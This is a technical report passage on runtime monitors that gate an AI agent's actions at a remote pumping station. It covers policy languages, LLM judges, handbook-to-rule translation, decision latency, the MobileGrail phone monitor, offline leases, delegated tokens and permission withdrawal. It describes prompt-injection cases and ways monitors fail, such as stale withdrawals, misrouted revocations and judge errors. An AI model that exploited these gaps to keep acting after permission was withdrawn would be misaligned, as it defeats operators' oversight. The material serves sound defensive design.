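A programmer supplies the condition `approved_supplier` as a piece of code, so the language can express almost anything a program can compute. However, a reader cannot tell from the rule's text what the condition does, and proving something about a whole rule set requires analysing that code as well. Ray classifies AgentSpec as a gate with exactly checkable conditions, so the theorem applies to it and it cannot enforce "every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation".

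Cedar seems the best fit for R1, since the rule needs no memory and the operator gains most from proofs about it. R2 and R3 need a stateful component whichever language the operator picks, but it is small enough that writing it in ordinary code that follows the state machine is also reasonable.

### When nobody can tell whether a rule will ever fire

Some mistakes make a rule pointless without making it invalid. For example, a rule that blocks orders only when the total is both above 500 and below 50 compiles but never blocks anything. Headquarters would like to find such rules automatically before installing them. Ray shows that whether this is possible depends on what the rules may do with counters.

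If rules can use two counters that go up and down, and can test whether a counter is zero, they can imitate any computer program. Ray constructs, for any program, a rule set that imitates it one step per action and reaches a forbidden state only if the program halts. A checker that could always tell in advance whether a rule set can ever block an action could therefore tell whether any given program halts, which has been known to be impossible since the 1930s. The monitor can still enforce these rules, because it only has to follow the counters one action at a time.

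The analysis is possible again if counters only go up and each rule compares a single counter, or that counter plus the proposed amount, with a fixed number. R2 qualifies because each day has its own counter, so the total never has to fall. With a limit of 500 whole euros, all totals above 500 have the same consequences, so the checker has to consider only 502 cases: the totals from 0 to 500, and "more". If the limit applied to each supplier separately, the checker could examine one imaginary supplier to cover them all, since no supplier's total affects another's. R3 adds only a yes-or-no state. Ray proves that the check is in the class PSPACE, so its memory use grows moderately with the size of the rule set, but the time it takes may grow exponentially.

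Rule writers can easily leave this class by accident. Crediting returned parts to the budget makes a counter go down, and "never open valves more often than you close them" compares two counters. One such addition does not necessarily make the analysis impossible. A real station can also cap every counter, which leaves a finite number of states that a program can search, given enough time. Ray's result therefore matters more to people who design rule languages than to the operator of one pumping station.

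### Why R4 needs a judge

R4 is also a safety property, but it is hard to enforce because it does not meet the assumption that the monitor gets exact answers. The monitor can look up whether an address belongs to a member of staff, but not whether a text contains personal data. For example, "The woman in the last house before the weir has no water again" contains no name, number or address, but her neighbours would know who she is.

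Ray uses almost the same rule, for an email assistant, as an example of a condition that only a fallible judge can evaluate. A *judge* is a learned model that estimates whether an action breaks a rule that has no exact test. Once the monitor relies on a judge, Ray's theorem no longer guarantees that R4 holds, because the judge can block actions that follow the rule and allow actions that break it.

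The operator can rely less on the judge. Messages to staff do not need a judge. Orders to suppliers could use a form with fields for part number, quantity and delivery date, which a program can check exactly. The judge would then be needed only for free text to outsiders, which the station may rarely have to send.

Google offers a hosted service in which a language model applies rules written in plain English. Help Net Security's *Google’s semantic governance policies can block an AI agent’s tool call*, a report from November 2026, describes the service as a preview. According to Google Cloud's *Semantic governance overview*, administrators write the rules, and nobody translates them into a policy language. A gateway intercepts each tool call that the agent's model proposes and sends it to the language model, along with the rules and the conversation. The language model checks whether the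 call complies with the rules and whether it matches what the user asked for. If either check fails, the gateway removes the call and returns a denial with a reason.

Google's example, which Help Net Security recounts, is close to R4. A finance team's agent may send unreleased quarterly results only to addresses inside the company. The judge allows an email to the controller and denies one to an outside investor with a copy to a private account. In another case, a planning document contains a hidden instruction to delete some drafts. The judge denies the deletion because the user never asked for it.

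Google engineer Deepti Sehrawat gives the main caveat in the same report: "Because verdicts come from an LLM, which is probabilistic, they may vary." She recommends reviewing verdicts in a dry run, which records what the service would have blocked but lets everything through. She also advises putting the facts that a policy depends on, such as the date of an earnings release, into the agent's instructions. Google's documentation includes constraints with numerical limits, such as one on refunds above 75 dollars, but an exact rule is better for comparing two numbers because it gives the same answer every time.

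This check runs in the cloud, so it needs the radio link. Google Cloud's *Configure semantic governance policies* lists eight cloud regions where the engine runs, and the sample configuration makes the gateway fail closed. The engine also cannot evaluate responses that the model streams, so Google tells customers to turn streaming off. To check free text offline, the station would need a judge small enough to run on site.

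### What gets lost between prose and rules

R1 to R4 are already unusually precise. Most organisations start from a handbook, and somebody has to turn its sentences into rules.

Terms that the handbook never defines cause errors that later checks cannot find. Vatsa and colleagues describe a musician who lets "band members" download her new album. If the translator gives every user a role and lets anyone with the role "band member" download, members of any band can download the album. The solver cannot detect this error, because its vocabulary has no term for belonging to a particular band. At the station, "outsider" could cause the same problem, because the personnel department regards a contract engineer with a company email address as an outsider, while everybody on site regards the engineer as a colleague.

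People often leave exceptions to a rule unwritten. Under R3, the agent must do nothing after the operator withdraws permission, but it is unclear whether that rules out closing valve 3 if it is open at that moment. An engineer would probably close it, but the state machine above blocks the attempt. Written exceptions can also be lost. Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy report that language models silently drop qualifiers such as "for their team" and turn "the assigned nurse" into any nurse.

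A less obvious way to lose a prohibition is to write no rule for it because the default already blocks everything. Suppose the handbook forbids opening valve 7 during maintenance, but the translator leaves this out. If somebody later adds a rule that lets the agent open any valve during a flood, the agent can then open valve 7 in a flood even if maintenance is under way. An explicit prohibition would make the conflict visible, and Cedar would resolve it by letting the prohibition win, which may be the wrong answer in a flood. Vatsa and colleagues' system sends a conflict between two requirements back to a reviewer before the model writes the final rules.

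Finally, the handbook may permit opening valves 3 and 5 without mentioning valve 6. Either the list is complete and valve 6 must stay shut, or the handbook's author never considered valve 6. The text doesn't show which, so AutoCedar prompts the reviewer to say whether the listed cases are the only ones permitted.

Automatic translation still makes many errors in recent tests, but the rates depend heavily on the method and on how success is defined. Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy had a Claude model translate 372 access rules from earlier research into Rego. With a single prompt, 15.3% of the rules became code that compiled and passed the style checker and the tests. With a pipeline that first extracts who may do what under which conditions, 50.3% did. Most of the gap comes from rules for which a method wrote no code. On the 77 rules for which both methods wrote code, the single prompt succeeded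 on 74.0% and the pipeline on 90.9%.

Even these successes may misstate what the sentence means, because the pipeline derives the tests from its own reading of the sentence, so a misreading would affect both the rule and the test. Of the eight sentences that called for a prohibition, the single prompt produced a working one for three and the pipeline did so for seven. Eight cases are too few to estimate a reliable rate, but a missing prohibition is about the worst translation error for a monitor.

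Vatsa and colleagues used a stricter test. For 200 rule sets with known correct versions in Cedar, they had the solver check whether the translation permitted exactly the same requests as the correct version. Direct generation by a language model succeeded in 66.0% of cases and AutoCedar in 89.0%. In AutoCedar, a reviewer (a person or another model) approves the meaning of each sentence before the model writes the rules. The English sentences were a language model's paraphrases of formal specifications, so they were probably tidier than a real handbook.

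The difference was larger on requirements documents for course registration, conference management and health care. AutoCedar's rules gave the correct decision on 268 of 316 requests, while directly generated rules did so on 109. Requests that the generated vocabulary could not express counted as failures.

AutoCedar finished 197 of the 200 cases, but 19 of the finished rule sets differed from the correct version. The system returns a rule set only after the solver has confirmed that it fits the approved meaning, so in those 19 cases the approved meaning itself must have been wrong or incomplete, which the solver's proof cannot correct.

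Translating finished rules back into English can help catch misunderstandings. *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs* (2026) describes a system that does this for each rule. A separate model call compares the translation with the original text, and a person reviews the rules it flags. According to the paper, a common measure, word-for-word agreement with one annotator's rules, understates quality because two differently written rules can mean the same thing. The system runs on a local server with two consumer graphics cards, so the organisation's policy text does not have to leave the building.

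Headquarters can translate the handbook once, without time pressure, instead of leaving the work to the station. An engineer who knows the valves can then read the result before the monitor receives it. Rules R1 to R3 are few and short enough that the engineer might as well write them by hand.

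## How long a local decision takes

Headquarters can spend days translating a handbook, but the monitor has to apply the finished rules while the agent waits. It must intercept the request, decide, and dispatch the result before the action becomes irreversible. This gives the monitor a time budget:

t(intercept) + t(decide) + t(dispatch) < W

The window W depends on whether the monitor holds the command while it decides. Some monitors let the command through, watch it, and send a stop command if needed. Their window ends when the valve or lock has moved too far to undo. If a monitor holds the command, nothing moves until the monitor releases it, so the window is how long the action can be delayed and still be useful.

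Suppose the pressure in the lower town is 2.6 bar, falls by 0.1 bar a second and must stay above 2 bar. The agent then has six seconds. If valve 3 takes two seconds to open, the monitor has four seconds to decide. Even its slow decisions must fit within those four seconds, so a low median decision time is not enough.

### Timings from a home-automation testbed

Zhan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Systems-Level Attack Surface of Edge Agent Deployments on IoT*, timed commands in a home-automation system that they use daily. Its agents ran on a Mac mini, an Android phone and a small Intel PC. The agents exchanged messages over MQTT, a lightweight protocol common among connected devices, through a message broker on the Mac mini. The Intel PC passed commands to Home Assistant, the program that controls the lights, switches and other devices. The agents' language models ran in the cloud, and their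 response time isn't counted because the timings start only once an agent has issued a command.

The main measurement covers 150 commands that toggled a light:

| Stage | Mean | 95% of commands took at most |
|---|---|---|
| Message from agent to broker | 36.4 ms | 38 ms |
| Reading the device's state | 28.6 ms | 31 ms |
| Command to the device | 27.6 ms | 64 ms |
| Confirming the change | 24.1 ms | 31 ms |
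| Whole sequence | 116.7 ms | 152 ms |

Slower hardware lengthens these times. When the small Intel PC sent the message, the first stage alone took about 64 ms.

Zhan and colleagues compare the total of about 117 ms with the time devices take to act: about 500 ms for a door lock, 1 to 2 seconds for a motorised valve, and less than 5 ms for a solid-state relay, an electronic switch without moving parts. They conclude that a monitor can intervene in time for locks and valves but not for relays. They did not measure the device times, and their testbed contained neither a lock nor a valve.

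The comparison is also weaker than it looks, because the 117 ms interval ends only when Home Assistant has confirmed the change. The light is already on by then, so a monitor that relied on the confirmation would observe the action without preventing it. The same applies to a lock, because the confirmation cannot arrive before the bolt has moved unless the device reports success early.

A watching monitor would therefore have to react to the first message, which reaches the broker after about 36 ms. A stop command sent the same way takes another 64 ms (36.4 for the message and 27.6 for the command to the device). The monitor would have roughly 400 of the lock's 500 ms left to decide, and the stop command would work only if the lock can reverse halfway. Zhan and colleagues did not build a monitor that blocks actions.

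A monitor that blocks beforehand would sit just before the command to the device and add only its own decision time. It could block a relay as easily as a valve, since the relay cannot switch until the command arrives. The drawback is that every command has to wait for the monitor's decision. In *Persona Guardrail*, Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues (2026) describe a guard for Uber's customer-facing agents and point out that a check that can block cannot run in the background, so its whole delay adds to the response time.

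### Fixed rules, small classifiers and larger models

Checking fixed rules takes almost no time. In *Governed MCP*, five checks and a log entry took 11.3 microseconds (0.0113 ms) on average over 64 harmless calls, on a desktop computer with an eight-core AMD processor. Searching the arguments for known attack phrases took two thirds of that time. The rate-limit check, which like R2 compares a counter with a number, took 0.02 microseconds.

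These figures assume that the facts are already in memory. R1 needs a fresh pressure reading, and reading a device's state in the home testbed took about 2,500 times as long as evaluating all the rules in *Governed MCP*. Edge Skillguard's millisecond per decision includes such a reading. R1's decision time therefore probably depends far more on the connection to the sensor than on the speed of the rule.

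The judge that R4 needs is slower. The fastest kind is a small classifier, which assigns a text to a category instead of writing an answer. *AgentRedBench* (Dingeto and Leeney, 2026) presents one with 142 million parameters. On a single core of an Apple M-series processor, it took a median of 39 ms, and 95% of checks finished within about 72 ms. A version with 23 million parameters took 9.5 ms.

This classifier looks for planted instructions in the text that tools return to an agent and does not check proposed actions. Its speed is more relevant to R4 than its accuracy. A model of the same size should take about as long to check an outgoing message of similar length, but someone would first have to train it to recognise personal data.

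*Governed MCP* also uses a general-purpose model with 7 billion parameters to check each call. To save time, the monitor compares the scores that the model gives to "Safe" and "Dangerous" as the next word, instead of having it write an answer. This took 358 ms per check over 150 checks on the same desktop. The more compressed version of Llama Guard 3, an 8-billion-parameter safety model that writes out its verdict, took 851 ms there. Faster hardware shortens these times considerably, and Dingeto and Leeney give 25 to 50 ms for guards of about this size on a server graphics card.

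The 358 ms figure also comes from a favourable setup, with the model running under ordinary inference software. When the model ran inside the paper's experimental operating system, checks on a different set of requests averaged 2.6 seconds. The software there read each request one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, taking about 79 ms per token.

| Method | Time per decision | Hardware |
|---|---|---|
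| Fixed rules, *Governed MCP* | 0.011 ms (mean) | Desktop processor |
| Classifier, 23 million parameters, Dingeto and Leeney | 9.5 ms (median) | One Apple core |
| Classifier, 142 million parameters, Dingeto and Leeney | 39 ms (median) | One Apple core |
| Model, 7 billion parameters, one-word verdict, *Governed MCP* | 358 ms | Desktop processor |
| Model, 8 billion parameters, written verdict, *Governed MCP* | 851 ms | Desktop processor |

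All of these times fit into the four seconds that valve 3 leaves, and they are short compared with the time the agent itself takes. *Governed MCP* reports a speed of about 12.7 tokens a second for its own system. At that speed, an agent needs about four seconds to write 50 tokens, so a check of 358 ms adds less than a tenth to that time.

### MobileGrail, a monitor on a phone processor

*MobileGrail* (Zhang, Li and Chen, 2026) presents a monitor with 2 billion parameters for agents that operate phone apps by tapping and typing. Most earlier monitors of this kind send every screen to a hosted model, including those showing payments, messages and medical records. MobileGrail keeps the screens on the device. Before each step, it receives the user's request, the current screenshot with its text, the proposed action, up to three earlier steps, and its own notes from the previous step.

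The monitor needs the notes because the fact that shows an action is unsafe may have appeared many steps earlier. In the paper's example, a user asks the agent to send 30 dollars to Daniel, and at step 2 the agent finds Daniel's number in a chat. At step 6 it selects a recipient with a different number. By step 9, when the agent is about to confirm the transfer, the short history no longer includes step 2, and the screen alone doesn't show that the recipient is wrong.

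Zhang and colleagues call these notes the task state. One part lists what the user has authorised, including details the agent found while working, such as Daniel's number and where it came from. Another lists instructions and actions that nobody authorised, so that the monitor does not later treat a planted instruction as the user's. The last part lists completed operations, so that the monitor can detect when an agent repeats a payment the user wanted only once. The monitor rewrites the notes in the same run that produces its decision.

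To see what the notes contribute, Zhang and colleagues trained versions of the monitor with parts of the notes missing. With full notes, the monitor intercepted 82.8% of violations and interrupted 20.5% of legitimate tasks. Without the record of what was and wasn't authorised, it intercepted 73.1% and interrupted 31.9%. In 35 pairs of identical actions, one authorised and one not, the monitor judged both actions correctly in 22 pairs with full notes and in 7 without the authorisation record. Leaving out the list of completed operations made no statistically significant difference.

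MobileGrail uses two separate labels at each step. "Unsafe" means that the action would itself break the user's authorisation or the safety policy. In the example, this applies only to the confirmation at step 9. "Block" means that the monitor should intervene now. It may do so from step 6, when the evidence first shows that the agent has departed from the user's request, and must do so at step 9. A monitor with only one label has to label early steps unsafe to intervene early, and may then learn to stop harmless tasks that begin the same way.

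Irreversible taps are not always obvious. In Dropbox, tapping "Delete link" opens a confirmation dialogue, but tapping "Share" after choosing a recipient shares the file at once. Zhang and colleagues therefore do not penalise the monitor for labelling such an unauthorised step unsafe when a confirmation follows.

They trained it in 32 apps that log what each action changes, which shows exactly which step caused a violation. First the small model learned to imitate the notes, explanations and decisions of a large one, Gemini 3.8 Flash, on 21,605 steps. Reinforcement learning then adjusted its timing with these rewards for the second answer:

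| Step | Reward for blocking | Reward for allowing |
|---|---|---|
| Before or outside the intervention window | −1 | +1 |
| Inside the window, before the violation | 0 | 0 |
| The violation itself | +2 | −2 |

A correct "safe" or "unsafe" earned a further point, and a wrong one lost a point. The zero scores let the monitor intervene at any time within the window, and the penalty for missing the violation is twice the penalty for blocking too early.

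The test set contained 210 recorded tasks with violations, each paired with a legitimate version. The trained monitor recognised and blocked 76.2% of violations, compared with 64.5% for the same base model given detailed written instructions. It intervened prematurely, before the window opened, on 5.2% of violations, compared with 58.6% for the base model. It interrupted 15.7% of legitimate tasks at least once, down from 75.7%. The hosted Gemini model that served as the monitor's teacher recognised and blocked 95.5% of violations and interrupted 7.6% of legitimate tasks, but it intervened prematurely on 13.4% of violations.

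In a live test on 110 tasks, guarding an agent with MobileGrail reduced fully successful attacks from 13 to 3 and raised completed tasks from 48 to 58. The agent completed more tasks because the monitor explains each block, so the agent can return to what the user wanted. Partly successful attacks rose from 12 to 18 because an attack that the monitor stops halfway counts as partly successful.

On the Snapdragon 8 Elite, a phone processor, MobileGrail took a median of 4.70 seconds per decision, compared with 5.11 seconds for Gemini queried over the network from the same device. One MobileGrail decision in ten took more than 7.39 seconds. The version timed here writes shorter explanations than the one that intercepted 76.2% of violations, stores its parameters in 4 bits each and was trained without reinforcement learning. It intercepted 71.4% of violations and intervened prematurely for 6.6%.

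Zhang and colleagues cut the median decision time from 9.33 seconds to 7.66 by reusing the processed form of earlier screenshots and of the fixed instructions, then to 5.94 by compressing the model's parameters from 8 to 4 bits, and finally to 4.70 by shortening the explanations. Reading about 2,300 tokens of input and writing about 73 tokens of output each take about half of the remaining time.

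A decision can still be slow without a network round trip. MobileGrail has less than a third as many parameters as the model in *Governed MCP* but takes 13 times as long, because it reads screenshots, writes an explanation and runs on a phone processor. A five-second delay would hardly matter for a gasket order, but MobileGrail would miss the four-second limit for valve 3 at the pumping station more than half the time.

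Slow decisions also lengthen the time between check and action. A pressure reading taken before a five-second model consultation is five seconds old when the valve starts to move, so R1 should run after the model, immediately before dispatch.

### When the round trip matters

The phone comparison is weak evidence about network delay. The test device was in a remote facility run by Qualcomm, the maker of the processor, so its connection was probably better than a pumping station's radio link. Most of Gemini's 5.11 seconds must have been computing time, since a round trip of half a second would account for only a tenth of the total. Another hosted model, Kimi-K2.6, had a median of 25.4 seconds in the same test, so with large models, the choice of model can easily affect response time more than the distance to it.

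When headquarters can decide quickly, the network round trip accounts for most of the station's wait. For example, looking up whether permission is still in force takes microseconds, so the station spends almost all its waiting time on the network.

A device that asks a remote server for a decision must wait at least as long as the signal takes to travel there and back. Light in a glass fibre covers about 200,000 kilometres a second, so a server 500 kilometres away cannot answer in less than 5 ms. A geostationary satellite orbits at about 35,800 kilometres, and the question and answer must each travel up and down once, which takes at least about 480 ms. Actual delays are longer because devices wait their turn on the radio channel, data waits in routers, and the network resends lost data.

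Slow cases matter more for the time budget than the typical one, and a mean well above the median suggests that they occur. Gemini's mean was 6.32 seconds, 1.2 seconds above its median, while the local model's was 5.07 seconds, only 0.4 seconds above. An average also does not show how long a connection can be lost, which in the home testbed was once 36 seconds. The pumping station's operator should plan around the slowest answers and would need measurements from the station's own link, taken over weeks and in bad weather.

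### A split between device and cloud

*The Cognitive Firewall* (Lan and Kaul, 2026) divides the checks between a browser on the user's computer and a server. The agent reads and acts on web pages, in which an attacker may have hidden instructions.

The first stage runs in the browser and checks for text that the agent would read but a person could not see, such as transparent text or text with a font size of zero. If it finds any, it stops the task. Otherwise the text goes to a language model on the server, which checks for attempts to manipulate the agent and then drafts a plan. The last stage also runs locally and uses fixed rules to block requests to unlisted websites, as well as requests that change data if the user asked only for information.

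In a test with 1,000 samples, about two thirds of them attacks, the first stage took a mean of 0.06 ms and the server stage 288 ms. The server was a stand-in that Lan and Kaul configured to approximate a company's cloud service, so the 288 ms was not measured on a real network. The first stage stopped 13.1% of the attacks, the server 47.6% and the final rules 38.2%. Six attacks, or 0.88%, got through.

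Lan and Kaul claim that the local stage is about 17,000 times faster than the cloud, but their figures do not support this. Dividing the cloud's 288 ms by the local 0.06 ms gives 4,800, and even the 0.02 ms in their summary gives only 14,400. The 0.06 ms probably covers only the checks for hidden text, because the design also includes a language model of about 3 billion parameters in the browser, which could hardly answer that quickly.

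Which actions benefit from the faster local stage matters more than the exact ratio. The first stage can block a page but cannot approve one, so every harmless task still waits for the server, and the whole sequence can take about 950 ms. A fast local stage speeds up ordinary work only if it can also give final permission. The local stage at the pumping station can, because no further check is needed once it confirms that valve 3 is on the list, the pressure is within range and permission is in force.

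### The average time of a staged monitor

Zhan and colleagues suggest a similar division for small devices, with fast local checks for everything and a later check in the cloud for high-stakes actions. Suppose the station's monitor applies fixed rules to every action, passes 10% on to a small classifier and refers 1% to headquarters. The rules take 0.01 ms and the classifier 39 ms, and the query to headquarters takes an assumed 150 ms. The average is then

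0.01 + 0.10 × 39 + 0.01 × 150 = 5.41 ms

Hardly any action takes 5.41 ms. If the actions that go to headquarters have passed through the classifier first, the times look like this:

| Share of actions | Stages | Waiting time |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | Rules | 0.01 ms |
| 9% | Rules and classifier | 39 ms |
| 1% | Rules, classifier and headquarters | 189 ms |

The slowest 1% of decisions still wait for the network, and the average doesn't show how long. Over a geostationary satellite, the query would take at least 480 ms instead of 150, but the average would rise only to 8.7 ms. If the link failed and the monitor gave up after five seconds, the average would still be only about 54 ms, even though none of the referred actions would have received an answer. If a person at headquarters has to decide, the wait could be minutes or hours.

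*Beyond Scaling* estimated that a common task takes 50 to 100 actions. If each action has an independent 1% chance of going to headquarters, a task with 100 actions has a 63% chance of waiting for the network at least once.

The percentages in this example are assumptions, and the result depends on them more than on the speed of the rules. Replacing the classifier with a model as slow as MobileGrail would raise the average from 5.4 ms to about 470 ms. The times also come from a desktop and an Apple processor, and a cheap industrial gateway would probably be slower.

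The classifier must also be accurate enough to settle nine in ten of the cases it receives. *Governed MCP* warns against using just any small model. One with 135 million parameters stopped only about 13% of harmful requests in a standard test, and another with 500 million rejected about 70% of safe requests. The paper recommends training the small model on the large model's judgments, much as Zhang and colleagues did.

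How actions are assigned to stages matters more than the average decision time. If the operator divides decisions by risk, the first stage handles every valve opening, and free-text messages to outsiders go to a slower stage. An attacker who can write to the agent may be able to increase the share of slow decisions, for example by sending many messages that need a reply.

### Memory, energy and a shared processor

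A model takes up memory even when it has nothing to check. The 4.70-second version of MobileGrail needed 3.67 GiB for its own process, and the whole device used up to 5.83 GiB during the test. A gateway with 4 GiB could not run it alongside an agent. Zhang and colleagues also trained a 1.6-billion-parameter model that needed only 1.10 GiB, but it was slower, with a median of 5.64 seconds. Before compression, it intercepted 59.3% of violations. The 142-million-parameter classifier would need about 0.6 GB for its parameters at full precision. R1 to R3 need memory only for a valve list and a few numbers.

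Longer decisions use more energy. Assuming a phone processor draws 5 watts during a decision, a 4.7-second decision uses about 24 joules, and 500 of them would use roughly a fifth of a 15-watt-hour phone battery. At the same power, 500 classifier checks of 39 ms each would use nearly 0.2% of that battery. The difference is unimportant for a station on mains power but might matter for one that runs on a solar panel in winter.

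If the agent's model also runs at the station, the monitor can use the same model. *Governed MCP* does this to avoid keeping a second model in memory. It saves the agent's place in the conversation before each check and restores it afterwards, which takes about 0.05 ms in total.

Requests to a shared model queue because it can handle only one at a time. At 358 ms per check, it completes about 2.8 checks a second. The queue rarely affects a single agent, since it has to wait for the verdict anyway. Delays add up with several agents, or with one that proposes many actions at once. If ten requests arrive together, the last gets its answer after about 3.6 seconds.

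*Governed MCP* handles requests in order of arrival, so nine routine messages could delay a valve opening by more than three seconds. The station's monitor can avoid this by deciding R1 in a separate process that never calls the model and has reserved processor time.

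## Permissions, withdrawals and records when the device is offline

A monitor that decides within a millisecond can still be wrong if its rules or its permission went out of date while the radio link was down. The station therefore needs enough signed material to decide alone and a limit on how long it may rely on that material.

### What the station has to hold

Headquarters signs the file containing R1 to R4 with a private key. The monitor checks the signature with the matching public key, which an engineer installed with it. The file also has a version number, and the monitor refuses any version older than the one it holds, because the signature check alone would accept an old file. In *The AnyLog Edge Data Fabric*, Shadmon, Davidson and colleagues (2026) describe their own industrial data platform, which sends access policies to each site in advance. Software at the site enforces them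 during outages and denies any request that no policy covers.

To enforce R3, the station needs a lease as well as signed rules, because the rules stay valid after the operator withdraws permission. Headquarters renews the lease for as long as permission stands. The station also needs a clock, and storage that keeps the day's spending and all withdrawals of permission received so far, even if the power fails.

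Renewing a lease can also deliver new rules. *Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents* (Kaul, Lan and Gupta, 2026) describes a framework, AgentBound, in which the owner signs a long-term permission. This permission specifies the agent, its maximum scope, its schedule and an expiry date, but does not itself authorise any action. Before each work cycle, AgentBound derives a short-lived permission from it and adds the hash of the newest rules. A rule change therefore reaches the agent at the next cycle without a new signature on the long-term permission. AgentBound assumes a central service, so an isolated station could not start a new cycle.

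### Tokens that a holder can narrow

A token is a signed statement of what its holder may do. Suppose the station's agent needs to give a helper agent a small part of its own permission, enough to flush one pipe. It cannot ask headquarters for a new token while the link is down. *The Bureaucracy of Speed* (Parakhin, 2026) names two token formats, macaroons and Biscuit, that let a holder add restrictions offline.

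The issuer of a macaroon computes a code from a secret key and the token's contents. A holder who adds a restriction computes a new code from the old code and the restriction, and passes on the new code without the old one. The recipient cannot recover the old code, so it cannot remove the restriction. But the monitor needs the secret key to check a macaroon, and anyone who stole that key from the station could issue new ones. Biscuit is the better choice for an unattended building because it uses a chain of signed blocks, which the monitor can check with only the issuer's public key.

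Sharma and Shah require that a delegated permission never exceed its parent's scope, remaining budget or end time. In their example, a planning agent gives a summarising agent five minutes to read one case file and write a summary, with a budget of $1.50 and no external network access. *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (2026) proves that under such a rule, every permission in a chain of delegations stays within the scope of the first, because no delegation can widen it. The proof assumes that every protected action goes through the monitor.

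### Checking one token without a connection

Suppose headquarters issues token T-81 to the station's agent at 14:00. It allows the agent to open valves 3 and 5 to at most 60% until 14:15, under version 12 of the rules. The agent adds a block for its helper that allows only valve 3, only up to 40% and only until 14:10. At 14:07, with the link down, the helper asks to open valve 3 to 40%. The monitor then does the following:

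1. It verifies the signature on the first block with the public key in its own storage. A key that arrived with the token would prove nothing, since a forger could supply both.
2. It verifies the second block with a public key contained in the first. The helper cannot drop the second block, because presenting the first one alone requires a private key that the agent did not pass on.
3. It checks that the helper signed the request with its own private key, whose public counterpart the agent put in the second block. Without this check, anyone with a copy of the token could use it.
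4. It compares the time with both end times. The earlier one, 14:10, applies.
5. It looks for T-81 in its signed list of withdrawals and confirms that it holds version 12 of the rules.
6. It tests the request against both blocks. Valve 3 is in both, and 40% exceeds neither limit.
7. It reads the pressure, 4.1 bar, and applies R1.
8. It writes the decision to its log and then releases the command.

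Most of these steps need only stored keys and arithmetic. In *VERA* (2026), a scheme for withdrawing permissions from agents belonging to several organisations, the verifier likewise checks every delegation and withdrawal locally, using keys it obtained in advance. VERA's checkpoints also reveal when someone has replaced the withdrawal log with an older copy, but its guarantee covers only withdrawals the verifier has already received.

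This makes step 5 the weak one. If the link failed at 14:02 and headquarters withdrew T-81 at 14:03, the token still passes every check and the valve opens. The monitor could avoid this by checking each token with an online service, but every action would then require a network step. *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026) considers this extra step acceptable in most cases because network access is so widespread. A station with an unreliable radio link cannot count on that access, so it relies on the token's end time to limit the damage.

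### What a late withdrawal costs

Suppose headquarters renews a lease of length L, the link fails, and a moment later the operator withdraws permission. The monitor keeps allowing actions until its own clock shows that L has passed. If the clock may be slow by up to e, the actual time by then can be as late as L + e. An agent that takes r actions a minute can therefore take up to

r × (L + e)

actions that R3 forbids. With a lease of 15 minutes and four actions a minute, that is about 60 actions. A clock that is 30 seconds slow adds two more.

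The clock error can be small if the monitor counts elapsed time from when it requested the renewal instead of comparing two clocks. An ordinary quartz clock that drifts by 100 parts per million is off by 0.09 seconds after 15 minutes. After a restart, the monitor may not be able to measure how long it was off, so it should treat the lease as expired.

How long the station can work through an outage depends on how often it renews the lease. If it renews every 5 minutes, the last renewal is at most 5 minutes old when the link fails, so at least 10 minutes remain. In general, the station can work for at least L minus the renewal interval, or slightly less if its clock is fast. The following table ignores clock error and assumes four actions a minute.

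| Lease | Renewed every | Outage it survives, at least | Forbidden actions, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 minutes | 1 minute | 2 minutes | 12 |
| 15 minutes | 5 minutes | 10 minutes | 60 |
| 1 hour | 20 minutes | 40 minutes | 240 |
| 24 hours | 8 hours | 16 hours | 5,760 |

Frequent renewal helps a little, since a 15-minute lease renewed every minute lasts through at least 14 minutes of outage. But any setting that lets the station work offline for ten minutes also allows ten minutes of actions after a withdrawal, because the station cannot detect a withdrawal while it is offline.

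Parakhin suggests limiting each permission to a number of actions instead of a length of time. In a simulation, an agent that made 100 calls per time step under a 60-step lease made 6,000 calls after the withdrawal, compared with 50 when each permission covered 50 calls. The results did not vary between runs, so they do little more than confirm the arithmetic.

Limiting the number of actions is still useful when an agent malfunctions. While the agent works at its usual pace, a permission for 60 actions puts no more burden on the station than a 15-minute lease. If the agent starts taking 100 actions a minute, the lease allows 1,500 actions, while the counted permission still allows only 60. But an agent that acts once a day could use a counted permission for two months. The monitor can apply both limits and end the permission at whichever comes first.

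The bound L + e also assumes that the monitor checks the lease when an action takes effect. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (2026) points out that withdrawing a credential may not stop a job started with it or cancel another credential created with it. If the agent schedules a script at 13:55 to open valve 5 at 16:00, the monitor must check the lease at both times.

An expired lease also doesn't prove that its holder has stopped. Suppose headquarters sends a mobile control unit to take over the site, and the station's old computer, which froze halfway through a command, resumes and finishes it. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a remedy for this kind of problem, in which every command includes a number that increases with each change of ownership, and the target rejects commands with a number lower than the current one. Once the valve controller has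 registered owner 8, it rejects commands from owner 7.

### When a withdrawal arrives but changes nothing

While the link works, headquarters can withdraw a permission before its lease expires. *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* (Oswal and Cadeddu, 2026) describes a control service that checks a kill switch before it authorises each action, so a withdrawal takes effect at the next action. The station's monitor could keep such a switch in memory, and headquarters could set it with a signed message.

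Headquarters then has to find out whether the withdrawal worked, and an acknowledgement is weak evidence that it did. In *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026) ran eight gateways and supporting services on 16 cloud machines. Two receivers collected withdrawals, and each had to pass them on to four of the gateways. Both receivers acknowledged and stored a withdrawal, but a network rule stopped one of them from passing it on. That receiver's four gateways were assigned 112 of the 225 calls in the test. They allowed all 112, and every one took effect. With normal delivery, none of the 225 calls took effect.

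The count was the same in all 30 repetitions because the experimenters had fixed in advance which calls went to which gateway. The result shows that this failure can happen, but doesn't measure how often it does. In another test, an agent chose its own next steps after the withdrawal. The gateways refused all 31 of its later calls under normal delivery, but allowed 344 under the fault, and these caused 145 effects.

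Liu and colleagues count a withdrawal as complete only if every gateway confirms that it is enforcing the change and independent observation finds no forbidden effects during a set period. At the pumping station, the radio modem might acknowledge a message even if the monitor behind it has crashed or is still using an old file, so headquarters should wait for a signed confirmation from the monitor itself.

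If no confirmation arrives, headquarters can still use the lease to work out when the agent should have stopped. A working monitor stops it within L + e of the last renewal. Sharma and Shah also propose that the system report any part it cannot reach and alert a person if a withdrawal takes longer than the declared limit.

### One limit for several stations

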